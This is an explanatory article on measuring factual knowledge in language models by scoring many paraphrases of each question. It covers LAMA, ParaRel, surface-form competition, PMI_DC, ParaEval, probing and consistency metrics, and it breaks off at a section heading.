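# Scoring language models over many rephrasings to separate prompt sensitivity from missing factual knowledge

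## Why does one wrong answer not show that a fact is missing?

Language models often answer a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another that means the same. A single grade therefore depends on both what the model has learned and how the evaluator phrased the question, so one wrong answer does not show that the model lacks the fact. Paraphrase-aggregated scoring measures how much factual knowledge a model holds by asking it the same question in many wordings and combining the results.

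The questions here are "closed-book", meaning the model has no search engine or document to consult and has to answer from its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (France, capital, Paris). A wording is one way of asking for the object, such as "What is the capital of France?" or "Which city is the capital of France?". A paraphrase set is all the wordings for one fact, after someone has checked that they ask the same thing. Prompt sensitivity is a change in the model's answer or score when only the wording or format of the prompt changes.

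### From probabilities to an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this token comes next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps. For a question q and an answer a of n tokens:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

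If "New" has a probability of 0.6 as the first token, and "York" has a probability of 0.9 after "New", then "New York" has a probability of 0.54. Papers often report the natural logarithm of these probabilities. A log probability of −1 is about 37%, −2 is about 14%, and −3 is about 5%.

A decoding rule then turns the probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so in principle it returns the same answer each time. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so an answer with a probability of 10% appears in roughly one run out of ten. Because greedy decoding considers only the next token, it can choose an opening that leads to a less probable answer overall. A model can therefore produce a wrong answer even when it gives a right one more probability, as Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out*.

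### The LAMA test and its lower bound

The worry about single wordings goes back to the first large test of factual knowledge in language models. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built the LAMA benchmark from cloze sentences (sentences with a blank), such as "Dante was born in ___". They counted a model as knowing a fact if it put the right word in the blank. They wrote one template by hand for each relation in the main part of the test, inserted the subjects, and accepted only single-token objects. BERT-large, a Google model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of the facts in the largest collection, which covered 41 relations, and in its top ten for around 60%.

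Petroni and colleagues found that other templates gave better results for some relations and worse results for others. They concluded that the score from a hand-written template is a lower bound on the factual knowledge in the model. They defended using such templates by comparing the model to an ordinary database. If the database stores a relation as "works-for" and the user asks for "is-working-for", the query returns nothing, but nobody concludes that the record is missing.

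Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, took the lower bound as a problem to work on. A model may have met a fact in sentences quite unlike the tester's template, they argued, and so the template may be a poor query for it. Their opening example concerns DirectX, a set of programming tools from Microsoft. They queried BERT in three ways:

| Wording | Top answer | "Microsoft" (log probability) | "Intel" (log probability) |
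|---|---|---|---|
| DirectX is developed by ___ | Intel | −2.21 | −1.06 |
| DirectX is created by ___ | Microsoft | −2.23 | −2.30 |
| ___ released the DirectX | Microsoft | −1.77 | below −3.19 |

A tester who used only the first template would have recorded that BERT does not know who makes DirectX. Changing "developed" to "created" makes BERT's answer correct, mainly by lowering the score of "Intel" from about 35% to about 10%. The score of "Microsoft" stays almost the same.

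Choosing and combining prompts raised the score of BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, from 31.1% to 39.6% on the same LAMA facts, so the old figure understated what one can get out of the model. As a measure of stored facts, it could also have been too high, because a model can fill a blank correctly without having stored the fact. Jiang and colleagues note that more than half of the answers for the "native language" relation are French, and a program that always picks the most common object for each relation scores 22.0%. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) also cites work in which BERT guesses LAMA answers from shallow cues in the words. A score from a single wording is a true lower bound on the facts a model has stored only after correct guesses are removed.

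### Why a model might answer "Intel"

Suppose a model answers "Intel" when asked who develops DirectX. The simplest explanation is that its parameters hold no link between DirectX and Microsoft, so no wording would produce the right answer except by chance. A model missing this fact still outputs an answer, usually a plausible one. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large mostly gave an object of the right type even when it was wrong. For "JDK is developed by ___", where the answer is Oracle, its top five predictions were IBM, Intel, Microsoft, HP and Nokia. That list includes Microsoft, so a model that associates DirectX only with computers could well give the right answer for some wordings.

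The model may know the fact but fail to retrieve it from that particular wording. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports an experiment that comes close to isolating this case by controlling the model's training text. The experimenters tested 300 facts that appeared in the training text only as plain statements. When all the other facts also appeared only as statements, the model retrieved almost none of the 300 through a list-style request (0.000) or a statement ending in a colon (0.024). When the experimenters wrote 20% of the facts as requests, all from outside the 300, the rates for the 300 rose to 0.744 and 0.880. The training text for the 300 facts had not changed, so the model had probably already stored many of them but could not retrieve them from the requests. Adding paraphrases of the plain statements for 5% of the facts had little effect (0.003 and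 0.062).

Finished models also depend on wording, though less strongly. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on checked paraphrases of factual and mathematical questions. They used deterministic decoding, so random sampling could not explain a change. Overall accuracy typically moved by no more than five points, but for up to 23% of the questions, the grade on the original wording differed from the grade that most wordings received. The factual benchmarks included "not attempted" as a grade, so some of these differences are between a wrong answer and no answer.

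A third possibility is that the model answered correctly and the scoring missed it. If the answer key contains only the string "Microsoft", a strict comparison rejects "Microsoft Corporation". In LAMA, BERT-large ranked "Labour" first for the party of Gordon Scholes, an Australian politician, but was marked wrong because the key has the Australian spelling, "Labor". When the evaluator scores answer strings by their probability, "Microsoft" and "Microsoft Corporation" also split the probability that belongs to a single answer, a problem researchers call surface-form competition.

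Faulty scoring can look like prompt sensitivity, since one wording may produce a bare name and another a full sentence, and a rigid scorer may accept only one of them. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared rigid scoring rules with grading by a second language model that judges meaning. When four open models were ranked under different prompts, the rank correlation between prompts was 0.31 with the rigid rules and 0.92 with the judge, where 1 means the same order every time. The paper concludes that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. That is too strong as a general claim, because Faghih and colleagues also graded free-form factual answers by a rubric and still found many changes. But the result is a good reason to check the grader before attributing differences to the wording.

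The model may also hold a wrong belief. Training may have taught it to associate DirectX firmly with Intel, perhaps because the two names often occur together, so it answers "Intel" however the question is phrased. This differs in principle from missing knowledge, because the model has stored something false. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, since a model with nothing stored may also give the same well-known name every time.

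The right way to fix a wrong answer depends on its cause. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, observe that a missing fact calls for a larger model or broader training data, whereas a failure of recall calls for later training that helps the model use what it already has. In their example, a model can answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, but fails when asked which band played its first gig there. Someone who scored only the second question would wrongly conclude that the model lacks the fact.

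### Probes and unstated knowledge

Some researchers try to avoid relying on a model's answers by looking inside the model. As a model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which the next layer takes as input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these hidden states, here to predict whether an answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues used a linear probe. It takes the model's hidden state after the model processes a question and a candidate answer, and returns a probability that the answer is correct. They trained it on about 2,000 questions and took care that these did not reveal the facts in the test.

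"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" calls a score "internal" if it may use the model's hidden states and "external" if it uses only the model's output probabilities. It compares the two by pairing every right answer with every wrong one, among many candidate answers to a question, and counting how often the right one scores higher. One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and in 1,000 samples it never produced "Volvo Buses", the answer in the key. A probe trained on the model's hidden states scored "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" above every wrong candidate.

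The argument that a model knows facts it doesn't state depends on the probe being simple. The probe has not learned who makes the B58, so whatever lets it pick out the right answer should already be in the model's hidden states. The probe-generation gap is the amount by which knowledge measured internally exceeds knowledge measured from output probabilities or generated answers. Gekhman and colleagues put the average relative gap at 40%.

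How much a probe adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a very small model 1,200 conclusions to check against their premises. Half were valid, but the model answered YES to all of them. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance, but the difference between the model's output scores for YES and NO already reached 0.89. The output scores contained the evidence, but a constant bias towards YES kept it from affecting the final answers. Correcting that bias with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. This shows how much an evaluator can miss by reading only the final answer. The result does not carry over directly to factual recall, because the task is logic and because Gekhman and colleagues do include output probabilities in their comparison.

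Testing only one wording can also make a known fact look missing. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge of a fact as an average over all paraphrases of the question, but their experiments used one wording per fact because sampling and grading a thousand answers per question already took a lot of computation. All their external scores therefore depend on that wording. If the model would have answered "Volvo Buses" to "Who manufactures the Volvo B58?", then it could express the fact, and the gap between its internal and external scores on this question reflects prompt sensitivity. Calderon and colleagues raise the possibility that the right prompt would elicit facts that seem accessible only through a model's internals.

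The definition in *Inside-Out* leaves room for the objection. It requires the internal score to beat every external score, including an average of output probabilities over many rewordings, which the study did not test. Testing that average alone would not settle the matter, because the probe was also given only one wording and might improve with more. A fair comparison would use the whole paraphrase set for both scores.

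### Asking more than once

Aggregation applies this idea to any factual test. The evaluator asks for one fact in many wordings, then either grades each answer and looks at the pattern, or combines each candidate answer's scores across wordings and picks the best candidate. A fact that the model gives under every wording is very probably stored and easy to recall. A fact it gives under only some wordings is either stored but hard to recall, or guessed. A fact it never gives may be missing, hidden behind a wrong belief, or stored but not elicited by the wordings tried. The result still depends on which wordings the evaluator includes. For DirectX, "Intel" has the higher average log probability over the first two wordings in the table, at −1.68 against −2.22 for "Microsoft". Adding the third wording puts "Microsoft" ahead, at −2.07 against at most −2.18 for "Intel".

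Rewording a question, for example from "developed by" to "created by", tests whether a different request retrieves the fact, while rewording the answer from "Microsoft" to "Microsoft Corporation" tests whether the scoring gives credit for it. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) reword the answers. They write several phrasings of every option in multiple-choice tests, including the wrong ones, and score each option by its most probable phrasing. They trained English and Spanish models on the same texts in translation, so that both should have learned the same facts. The models' scores differed by more than two points under standard scoring and by less than one point with the reworded options.

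An evaluator who rephrases the question but not the accepted answer can still misread the result. If the answer key doesn't include "Microsoft Corporation", the model can give that correct answer to all twenty wordings, and the evaluator will still count the fact as missing.

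## What happens when one answer can be written in several ways?

Surface-form competition can make an answer lose even when a model gives it more probability in total than any other. Suppose an evaluator asks which city hosts the headquarters of the United Nations, and a model's probabilities are as follows:

| Answer string | Probability |
|---|---|
| Boston | 0.30 |
| New York City | 0.22 |
| NYC | 0.15 |
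| New York | 0.10 |
| All other strings | 0.23 |

"Boston" is the most probable string, so an evaluator who compares strings one at a time marks the model wrong. But "New York City", "NYC" and "New York" are the same answer here, and their total probability is 0.47, far higher than Boston's. The model is marked wrong only because that probability is split across three strings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*.

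The sum is correct only if the three strings are mutually exclusive. "New York City" begins with "New York", so the probability that a model writes "New York" includes every case in which it goes on to write "City". The 0.10 in the table must therefore be the probability that the model writes "New York" and then stops.

Competition does less harm when the model writes its answer freely. Sampling would return New York in about 47 runs out of 100 and Boston in 30. Greedy decoding would probably succeed too, because "New York City" and "New York" both start with "New", which has a probability of at least 0.32 as the first token. The problem arises when an evaluator compares the probabilities of fixed strings, as in many multiple-choice tests. Holtzman and colleagues describe asking GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, for the most populous nation in North America. If the options are "USA" and "Canada",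 the model gives "USA" the higher probability. If the evaluator writes "U.S. of A." instead of "USA", the model gives "Canada" the higher probability.

### Correcting for rare strings

Nobody can list every way of writing an answer. Holtzman and colleagues instead divided each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt, because some strings are rare whatever the question. They call the result Domain Conditional PMI, where PMI is pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how much more likely one thing becomes given another.

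PMI_DC(x, y) = log [ P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain) ]

Here x is the question, y is an option, and x_domain is a short text that leads up to an answer without asking anything, such as "the answer is:". The evaluator picks the option with the highest score.

In their main example, a person wants to submerge himself in water and has to choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but it is a rare string, and "bathtub", which is not on the list, takes much of the probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the question raises the probability of "whirlpool bath" from 0.00001 to 0.001 and that of "puddle" from 0.001 to 0.005. Ranking the options by raw probability puts "puddle" first. Ranking them by PMI_DC puts "whirlpool bath" first, because the question made it 100 times more likely and made "puddle" only five times more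 likely.

Holtzman and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes on 16 multiple-choice test sets. Depending on model size, PMI_DC scored best or tied for best on 62.5% to 86.7% of the sets. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on six of these sets. The middle column gives its accuracy when each answer is scored by the average log probability of its tokens, a common way to keep long answers from losing merely because they are long.

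| Test | Raw probability | Average per token | PMI_DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

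The correction can also make results worse, as the last two rows show. Many wrong continuations in HellaSwag are odd sentences on their own, so dividing by how natural a string is discards useful evidence. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the right answers in ARC-Easy are often stock phrases, which the correction penalizes.

Reversing the COPA questions tested whether competition was behind the gains. The reversed version scores "the bar closed" as a continuation of "It was 3 AM so", rather than "it was 3 AM" as a continuation of "The bar closed because". Every option is then scored by the probability of the same string, so no strings compete. In one example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log probability from about −16 to −20 in the original direction, but left it at about −12 in the reversed one.

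Holtzman and colleagues conclude that competition is the main reason raw probability does worse. The overall scores support this less than the example does. Reversing the questions improved raw probability's score for only four of the eight model sizes, and for the largest the score fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues attribute PMI_DC's remaining advantage on the original questions to those questions' more natural phrasing.

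PMI_DC also doesn't add up the probabilities of the different ways of writing an answer. Suppose that in the United Nations example the neutral prompt gives "New York City" a probability of 0.04 and "Boston" 0.02, since New York is the answer to more questions. The ratios are then 5.5 for "New York City" and 15 for "Boston", so Boston's lead is larger than before. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, raise the general objection that an answer that fits many questions gets an artificially low score. This is a serious drawback for testing facts, because objects such as Paris or English are the right answer to many questions.

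### When competition cannot change the choice

Earlier work had inferred competition from gains in accuracy, which can have other causes. Wiegreffe and colleagues set out to measure it directly. For each listed option ℓ, they define G_ℓ as the set of all strings with the same meaning, including ℓ itself. Competition is the total probability on the strings in these sets that the evaluator did not list:

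SFC = Σ [ P(G_ℓ | x) − P(ℓ | x) ], summed over the listed options

Nobody can calculate this exactly without knowing every synonym. But unlisted synonyms cannot hold more probability than all unlisted strings together. Wiegreffe and colleagues call the total probability on the listed options PMA, for "probability mass on answer choices", so SFC is at most 1 − PMA. It follows that competition cannot have changed the choice when

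1 − PMA < P(top option) − P(second option)

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 to a question's two answer options, 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if every other string were a synonym of the second option, that option would reach only 0.40, so the first would still be more likely. With probabilities of 0.45 and 0.35, 0.20 is left for other strings, so the second option could reach 0.55 and overtake the first.

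An example can fail the condition even if competition changed nothing, since the unlisted strings may be unrelated to either option. In the United Nations example with "Boston" and "New York City" as the options, the unlisted strings have a total probability of 0.48 and the lead is only 0.08. Competition did decide the result in this case, but the bound alone could not have established that.

Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the condition to six models from the GPT-3 period on OpenbookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. When the prompt contained only the question, the condition ruled out competition in at most 19.6% of cases for one model and under 8% for the other five. They then listed the options with letters, added at least one solved example, and scored only the letter. With this format, the condition ruled out competition in more than 93% of cases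 for the three models that had further training after next-token prediction.

If competition between wordings of the same answer caused most of the errors, accuracy should have risen with the total probability on the listed options (PMA). It did for the two strongest models, with a rank correlation across prompts of 0.86 or higher on all three tests. For GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which were trained only to predict the next token, the correlation on MMLU was −0.84, so accuracy tended to fall as PMA rose. The accuracy of the larger GPT-3 davinci hardly depended on the prompt format.

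A further experiment explains how PMA can rise much more than accuracy. On MMLU, showing the models the options without the question raised PMA from 0% to 67% on average, but accuracy only from 24% to 30%, where chance is 25%. Adding the question raised PMA by another 3 points and accuracy by about 12. The options mostly indicate which strings are allowed, and a model can put nearly all its probability on those strings without giving the correct one the highest probability.

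Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that PMI_DC always helped when the prompt left out the options, and usually hurt the strongest models when the prompt included them. They therefore recommend lettered options without correction for instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions), and the bare question with correction for models that have only learned to predict text. The lettered format is less suitable for measuring recall, because a model given a list that includes "New York City" only has to recognise it.

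Evaluators still haven't agreed on one way to score options. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) ranked six small Norwegian models under two reasonable setups and got largely opposite orders (rank correlation −0.6). One setup scored full answer texts by raw probability, and the other scored answer letters and adjusted for length. The setups also differed in how they turned scores into a mark and averaged the marks over tasks, so the reversal has no single cause.

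### Several paraphrases for every option

The most direct remedy is to score more of the strings. Janeiro and colleagues do this with ParaEval, the method behind their comparison of English and Spanish models. For each option i they collect up to six strings, the original and five paraphrases, and keep only the best score:

score(i) = max over j of log P(aᵢ⁽ʲ⁾ | q)

Claude, a model from Anthropic, wrote the paraphrases and was instructed to vary their length. Janeiro and colleagues removed duplicates and any paraphrase that matched a string from another option. Fluent speakers on the team checked 20 paraphrases in each language and accepted 19 in English and all 20 in Spanish. This sample is small, given that the method depends on the paraphrases keeping their meaning.

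Taking the maximum would not fix the opening example, because the best string for New York has a probability of 0.22 and "Boston" has 0.30. The maximum helps when the test happens to list an unlikely string, such as "New York" at 0.10 against a rival at 0.15. When an answer's probability is split across several strings, the evaluator has to add their probabilities, but a sum favours whichever option has more strings on the list. Janeiro and colleagues compared both rules, along with the mean log probability, on ARC-Challenge with models of 3 billion parameters. Standard scoring put the English model 1.9 points ahead of the Spanish one. The gap was 0.5 points with the maximum, 1.4 with the sum and 6.0 with the mean. The mean does badly because one awkward paraphrase can lower the score of an answer whose other phrasings are likely.

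Before applying the method to all options, Janeiro and colleagues tested it separately on the right and wrong answers. Replacing only the right answer with its best paraphrase raised accuracy by about 8 points for the smallest English model and 14 for the two larger ones. Paraphrasing only the wrong options lowered accuracy by about 12 to 13 points. They take this as evidence that many errors under standard scoring come from the test's wording, even though the model has the knowledge.

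Their own figures for the English tests suggest a simpler explanation for much of the rise:

| Model and test | Original strings | Only the right answer reworded | All options reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ARC-Easy | 72.3% | 79.9% | 70.4% |
| 8B, ARC-Challenge | 54.4% | 68.2% | 56.7% |
| 1B, MMLU | 33.3% | 62.5% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 54.6% | 66.1% | 55.4% |

Rewording only the right answer gives it six chances to score highest, while each wrong option gets one. If all nine strings were equally likely to score highest, whether true or not, the right answer would win 67% of the time. The small model's MMLU score rises from 33.3% to 62.5%, which is close to that rate, and nearly all of the gain disappears when the wrong options are paraphrased too. Janeiro and colleagues warn that rewording one side inflates the scores. Only the last column is a fair comparison, and the totals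 there barely change.

With all options reworded, the small English model moved from wrong to right on 102 ARC-Easy questions and from right to wrong on 149. On a question about ecological relationships, the right answer "parasite-host" had a log probability of −4.2, below "mutualism" at −3.6, but its paraphrase "parasitism" scored −0.5 and was chosen. On another question, shortening the wrong option "the amount of distance traveled during motion" to "distance traveled" raised its score from −20.8 to −4.4, above that of the right answer. The model had got that question right only because the wrong option was clumsily worded. A paraphrase can also add information. For example, one replaces "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile" with "Streak test", the technical name of the procedure, which may be easier to associate with the question than the description.

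The clearest evidence for the method comes from models that should have the same knowledge. Besides the Spanish model, Janeiro and colleagues trained a second English model on the same documents as the first, reworded by translating them into Spanish and back. Standard scoring still put it 2.3 points behind the first English model on ARC-Easy and 4.4 behind on HellaSwag. With ParaEval, the ARC-Easy gap shrank to 0.1, and the second model scored 1.3 points higher than the first on HellaSwag. The usual corrections help less. On ARC-Easy without solved examples, the gap between the small English and Spanish models was 5.3 points with raw probability. PMI reduced it to 4.4, but dividing by the number of characters increased it to 5.9, and dividing by the number of tokens increased it to 8.0.

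ParaEval closed only part of that gap. The Spanish test had used English prompt words such as "Question" and "Answer". Replacing them with Spanish ones reduced the gap from 5.3 points to 4.0, and adding five solved examples reduced it to 1.8. Paraphrasing the options then brought it to −0.3, a slight lead for Spanish.

Larger models show the same tendency. Janeiro and colleagues pooled paraphrases from Claude, GPT and Gemini and gradually increased the number of paraphrases per answer option. On ARC-Challenge, the English-Spanish gap fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and from 4.0 to 2.7 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3-120B, both open models. With Claude's paraphrases alone, Qwen's gap fell only to 3.1, so the source and variety of the paraphrases matter. These large models did not learn from matched English and Spanish texts, so some of the remaining gap may be a real difference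 in what they know in each language.

This gap is between a model's scores in two languages. ParaEval does not use probes, so its results do not show how much rewording would shrink the probe-generation gap.

### How much prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring?

Rigid scoring can also be mistaken for prompt sensitivity, a problem that *Flaw or Artifact?* examines. The study tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, two small GPT models and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of its six benchmarks are multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions). The other three are NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH and SimpleQA (short factual questions). Each model answered every question with each of 12 prompt templates.

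The rigid scoring method for the multiple-choice tests compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options. Under this method, the open models' accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied widely with the prompt template. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash graded Gemma's written replies instead, the standard deviation was half a point.

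One template asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]", and another asks for "The answer is [choice]". A model following those instructions would not begin its reply with the bare option, so the bare option's probability is probably a poor guide to the model's choice. The improvement came from two changes made together, letting the model write a reply and using a more flexible grader.

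MATH is a useful control because the rigid method already recognised equivalent mathematical expressions there. Model rankings were about as stable with that method as with the judge, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 for each. Rule-based scoring can therefore produce stable rankings, provided that it recognises equivalent answers. On GPQA Diamond, by contrast, the judge raised the average correlation for the same four open models from 0.15 to 0.50, which still leaves their order quite unstable.

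The study's human graders also found more sensitivity than its conclusion suggests. For each benchmark, they graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of questions received the same verdict under every template, including any that the model always got wrong. This share ranged from 52% on GPQA Diamond to 88% on SimpleQA. The other 27% of questions changed between right and wrong at least once, even though the graders judged the answers by meaning. A stable average can hide such changes, because questions that become right offset others that become wrong.

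The templates are a narrow test for factual recall because they change the instructions, option labels and requested reply format, but not the question itself. In SimpleQA, 11 of the 12 templates only add an introductory line, such as one telling the model to think like a detective. The study therefore provides little evidence about what happens when an evaluator rephrases "Who developed DirectX?" as "Which company created DirectX?".

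### Grading answers in free text

When a model writes its own answer, the evaluator has to decide which strings count as correct. The simplest method is to add aliases to the answer key, so that "NYC" and "New York" count alongside "New York City". Janeiro and colleagues did this for two sets of trivia-style questions, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, using a language model to suggest aliases. For their smallest models, the gap between English and Spanish scores fell from 2.2 points to almost nothing on Natural Questions, and from 6.1 to 4.4 on TriviaQA. They added solved examples to the prompt at the same time, so the aliases account for only part of the change. They then used a panel of three language models to grade the answers, which brought every TriviaQA gap below 2 points. They take this further drop as a sign that even the extended answer keys were missing correct answers.

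Alias lists can also be too generous, since "New York" could mean the state rather than the city. Giving partial credit for shared words doesn't solve the problem, because a wrong answer can score higher than a right one. The word-overlap rule in *Flaw or Artifact?* gives "Fifty years" 0.5 against the key "50 years", although it is entirely correct, and would give "New York State" 0.67 against "New York City".

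Another method is to sample many answers, group them by meaning and count each group. In the United Nations example, a hundred samples would give about 47 for New York and about 30 for Boston, the same result as adding the probabilities. The evaluator does not need to know the possible strings in advance. But the grouping can merge answers that differ, such as New York City and New York State, or separate answers that mean the same thing. Sampling can also miss rare answers: one with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 samples. Wiegreffe and colleagues call such estimates noisy and point out that the method's inventors used it to measure a model's uncertainty, not to improve its accuracy.

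Most evaluators now use a language model to grade answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* compares a model's grades with those of human graders. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between the model and the people was 0.98 on SimpleQA, 0.86 on MATH and 0.67 on NarrativeQA. Agreement among the people themselves was only 0.69 on NarrativeQA, so part of the difficulty lies in the questions. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the grader changed each model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge by less than one point. However, Janeiro and colleagues cite studies in which model graders favoured longer answers, particular styles or their own output, and gave different verdicts when asked again.

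Small grading errors add up when an evaluator asks for each fact many times. Suppose a grader gets a random 2% of its verdicts wrong. A model that answers correctly under all 20 wordings of a question then has only a 67% chance of receiving 20 correct marks, so a third of the facts it always answers correctly will look inconsistent. A model that is wrong under all 20 has a 33% chance of being marked right at least once. Evaluators can avoid much of this by grading each distinct answer to a fact once and using that verdict for every wording that produced it. A mistaken verdict will then apply to all those wordings, so it won't look like a change in the model's answer.

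## How are sets of rephrased questions built, and how consistent are models on them?

Writing and checking separate wordings for thousands of facts would take too long, so researchers usually rephrase templates like LAMA's, such as "[X] premiered on [Y]", where [X] stands for the subject and [Y] for the object. However, one bad template affects every fact of its relation.

### ParaRel

In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, the set on which much later work is based. It has 328 templates for 38 of LAMA's relations, with between 2 and 20 templates per relation. They put it together in four steps:

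1. They took LAMA's own template for each relation.
2. They added the correct paraphrases from LPAQA, a set of prompts that Jiang and colleagues had collected automatically.
3. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, and turned suitable ones into templates.
4. They wrote further paraphrases by hand.

Two more experts then corrected the templates and discarded any they could not agree on.

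To check the result, Elazar and colleagues filled templates with real subjects and objects and asked graduate students whether pairs of sentences were paraphrases. The students agreed with the expected label for 95.5% of 156 paraphrases and 98.3% of 61 controls, which paired templates from different relations. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the students could reconsider every answer that differed from the expected one, and a template from another relation is much easier to reject than one whose meaning is slightly off.

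Different answers to rephrasings of a question contradict each other only if the question has a single right answer. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names Albania for one wording and Bulgaria for another is right both times. Elazar and colleagues therefore measured consistency only on the 31 relations where each subject has one right object. They also made the models choose from a list of the relation's possible objects, because BERT might otherwise complete "originally aired on ___" with a word like "tv". The list makes the task easier, and they expect consistency would be lower without it.

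### Counting pairs that agree

Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that receive the same answer, right or wrong. If a fact has n wordings and the model gives the answers a₁ to aₙ:

consistency = (number of pairs i < j with aᵢ = aⱼ) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

Suppose a model answers five wordings of a question about the capital of France with Paris, Paris, Paris, Lyon and Lyon. Of the ten possible pairs of answers, three agree on Paris and one agrees on Lyon, so consistency is 40%, although 60% of the answers are right. If the model changed one "Lyon" to "Paris", six of the ten pairs would agree.

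The ParaRel results below are averages over relations. Accuracy covers only LAMA's original template, and all-wordings accuracy is the share of facts the model gets right under every wording.

| Model | Accuracy | Consistency | All-wordings accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common object | 23.1% | 100% | 23.1% |
| BERT-large | 48.1% | 61.1% | 29.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 39.0% | 52.1% | 16.4% |
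| RoBERTa-large | 43.2% | 56.3% | 22.5% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 41.7% | 52.1% | 23.8% |

RoBERTa and ALBERT are successors of BERT, and all three are now of historical interest. Consistency varied widely between relations. BERT-large's was 92% for capitals but only 44% for owners. Even when two templates used the same words and the same grammatical link between subject and object, and differed only in things like tense or word order, BERT-large gave different answers for about a fifth of the pairs.

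### Consistent but wrong

A program that always gives the most common answer is perfectly consistent but usually wrong. Similarly, BERT-large wrongly named Microsoft as the developer of Yahoo! Messenger in all three wordings that Elazar and colleagues show. For iCloud, it gave three different wrong answers: Microsoft, Google and Sony.

Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a model has stored the right answer. Among facts that BERT-large got right under at least one wording, 65.2% of pairs of wordings produced the same answer. Among facts that it never got right, 48.1% did. A less accurate model can also be more consistent. A RoBERTa model trained on one million tokens was more consistent than one trained on 100 million (37.1% against 31.5%), but about half as accurate (11.2% against 22.1%). The model trained on less data was also smaller, which may explain part of the difference. Elazar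 and colleagues also trained a version of BERT only to give consistent answers, and it reached 80.8% consistency with 16.9% accuracy.

All-wordings accuracy is the share of facts that a model gets right under every wording. RoBERTa-base scored lower on this measure than the program that always names the most common object. BERT-large scored 29.5%, but its any-wording accuracy, the share of facts it got right under at least one wording, was 65.7%.

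All-wordings accuracy depends heavily on the number of wordings. A model with an independent 90% chance of being right on each wording would get every wording right for 81% of facts with two wordings, but for only 12% with twenty. ParaRel's relations have from two to twenty wordings, so their all-wordings accuracy is hard to compare. Consistency doesn't automatically fall as wordings are added. To measure correct recall pairwise, an evaluator can count only the pairs in which both answers are right, which gives 3 out of 10 in the Paris example.

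Some measures of consistency depend only on whether the answers are right. *RoParQ* (2025) uses three variants of each question and computes the standard deviation of the model's accuracy over them. It averages the standard deviations over all questions and reports the negative base-2 logarithm of the average, so a higher score means more consistency. A question with one right answer and two wrong ones has a standard deviation of 0.47. A question with three wrong answers has a standard deviation of 0 even if the answers all differ, so *RoParQ* would count the iCloud answers as perfectly consistent.

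### A cleaner set and larger models

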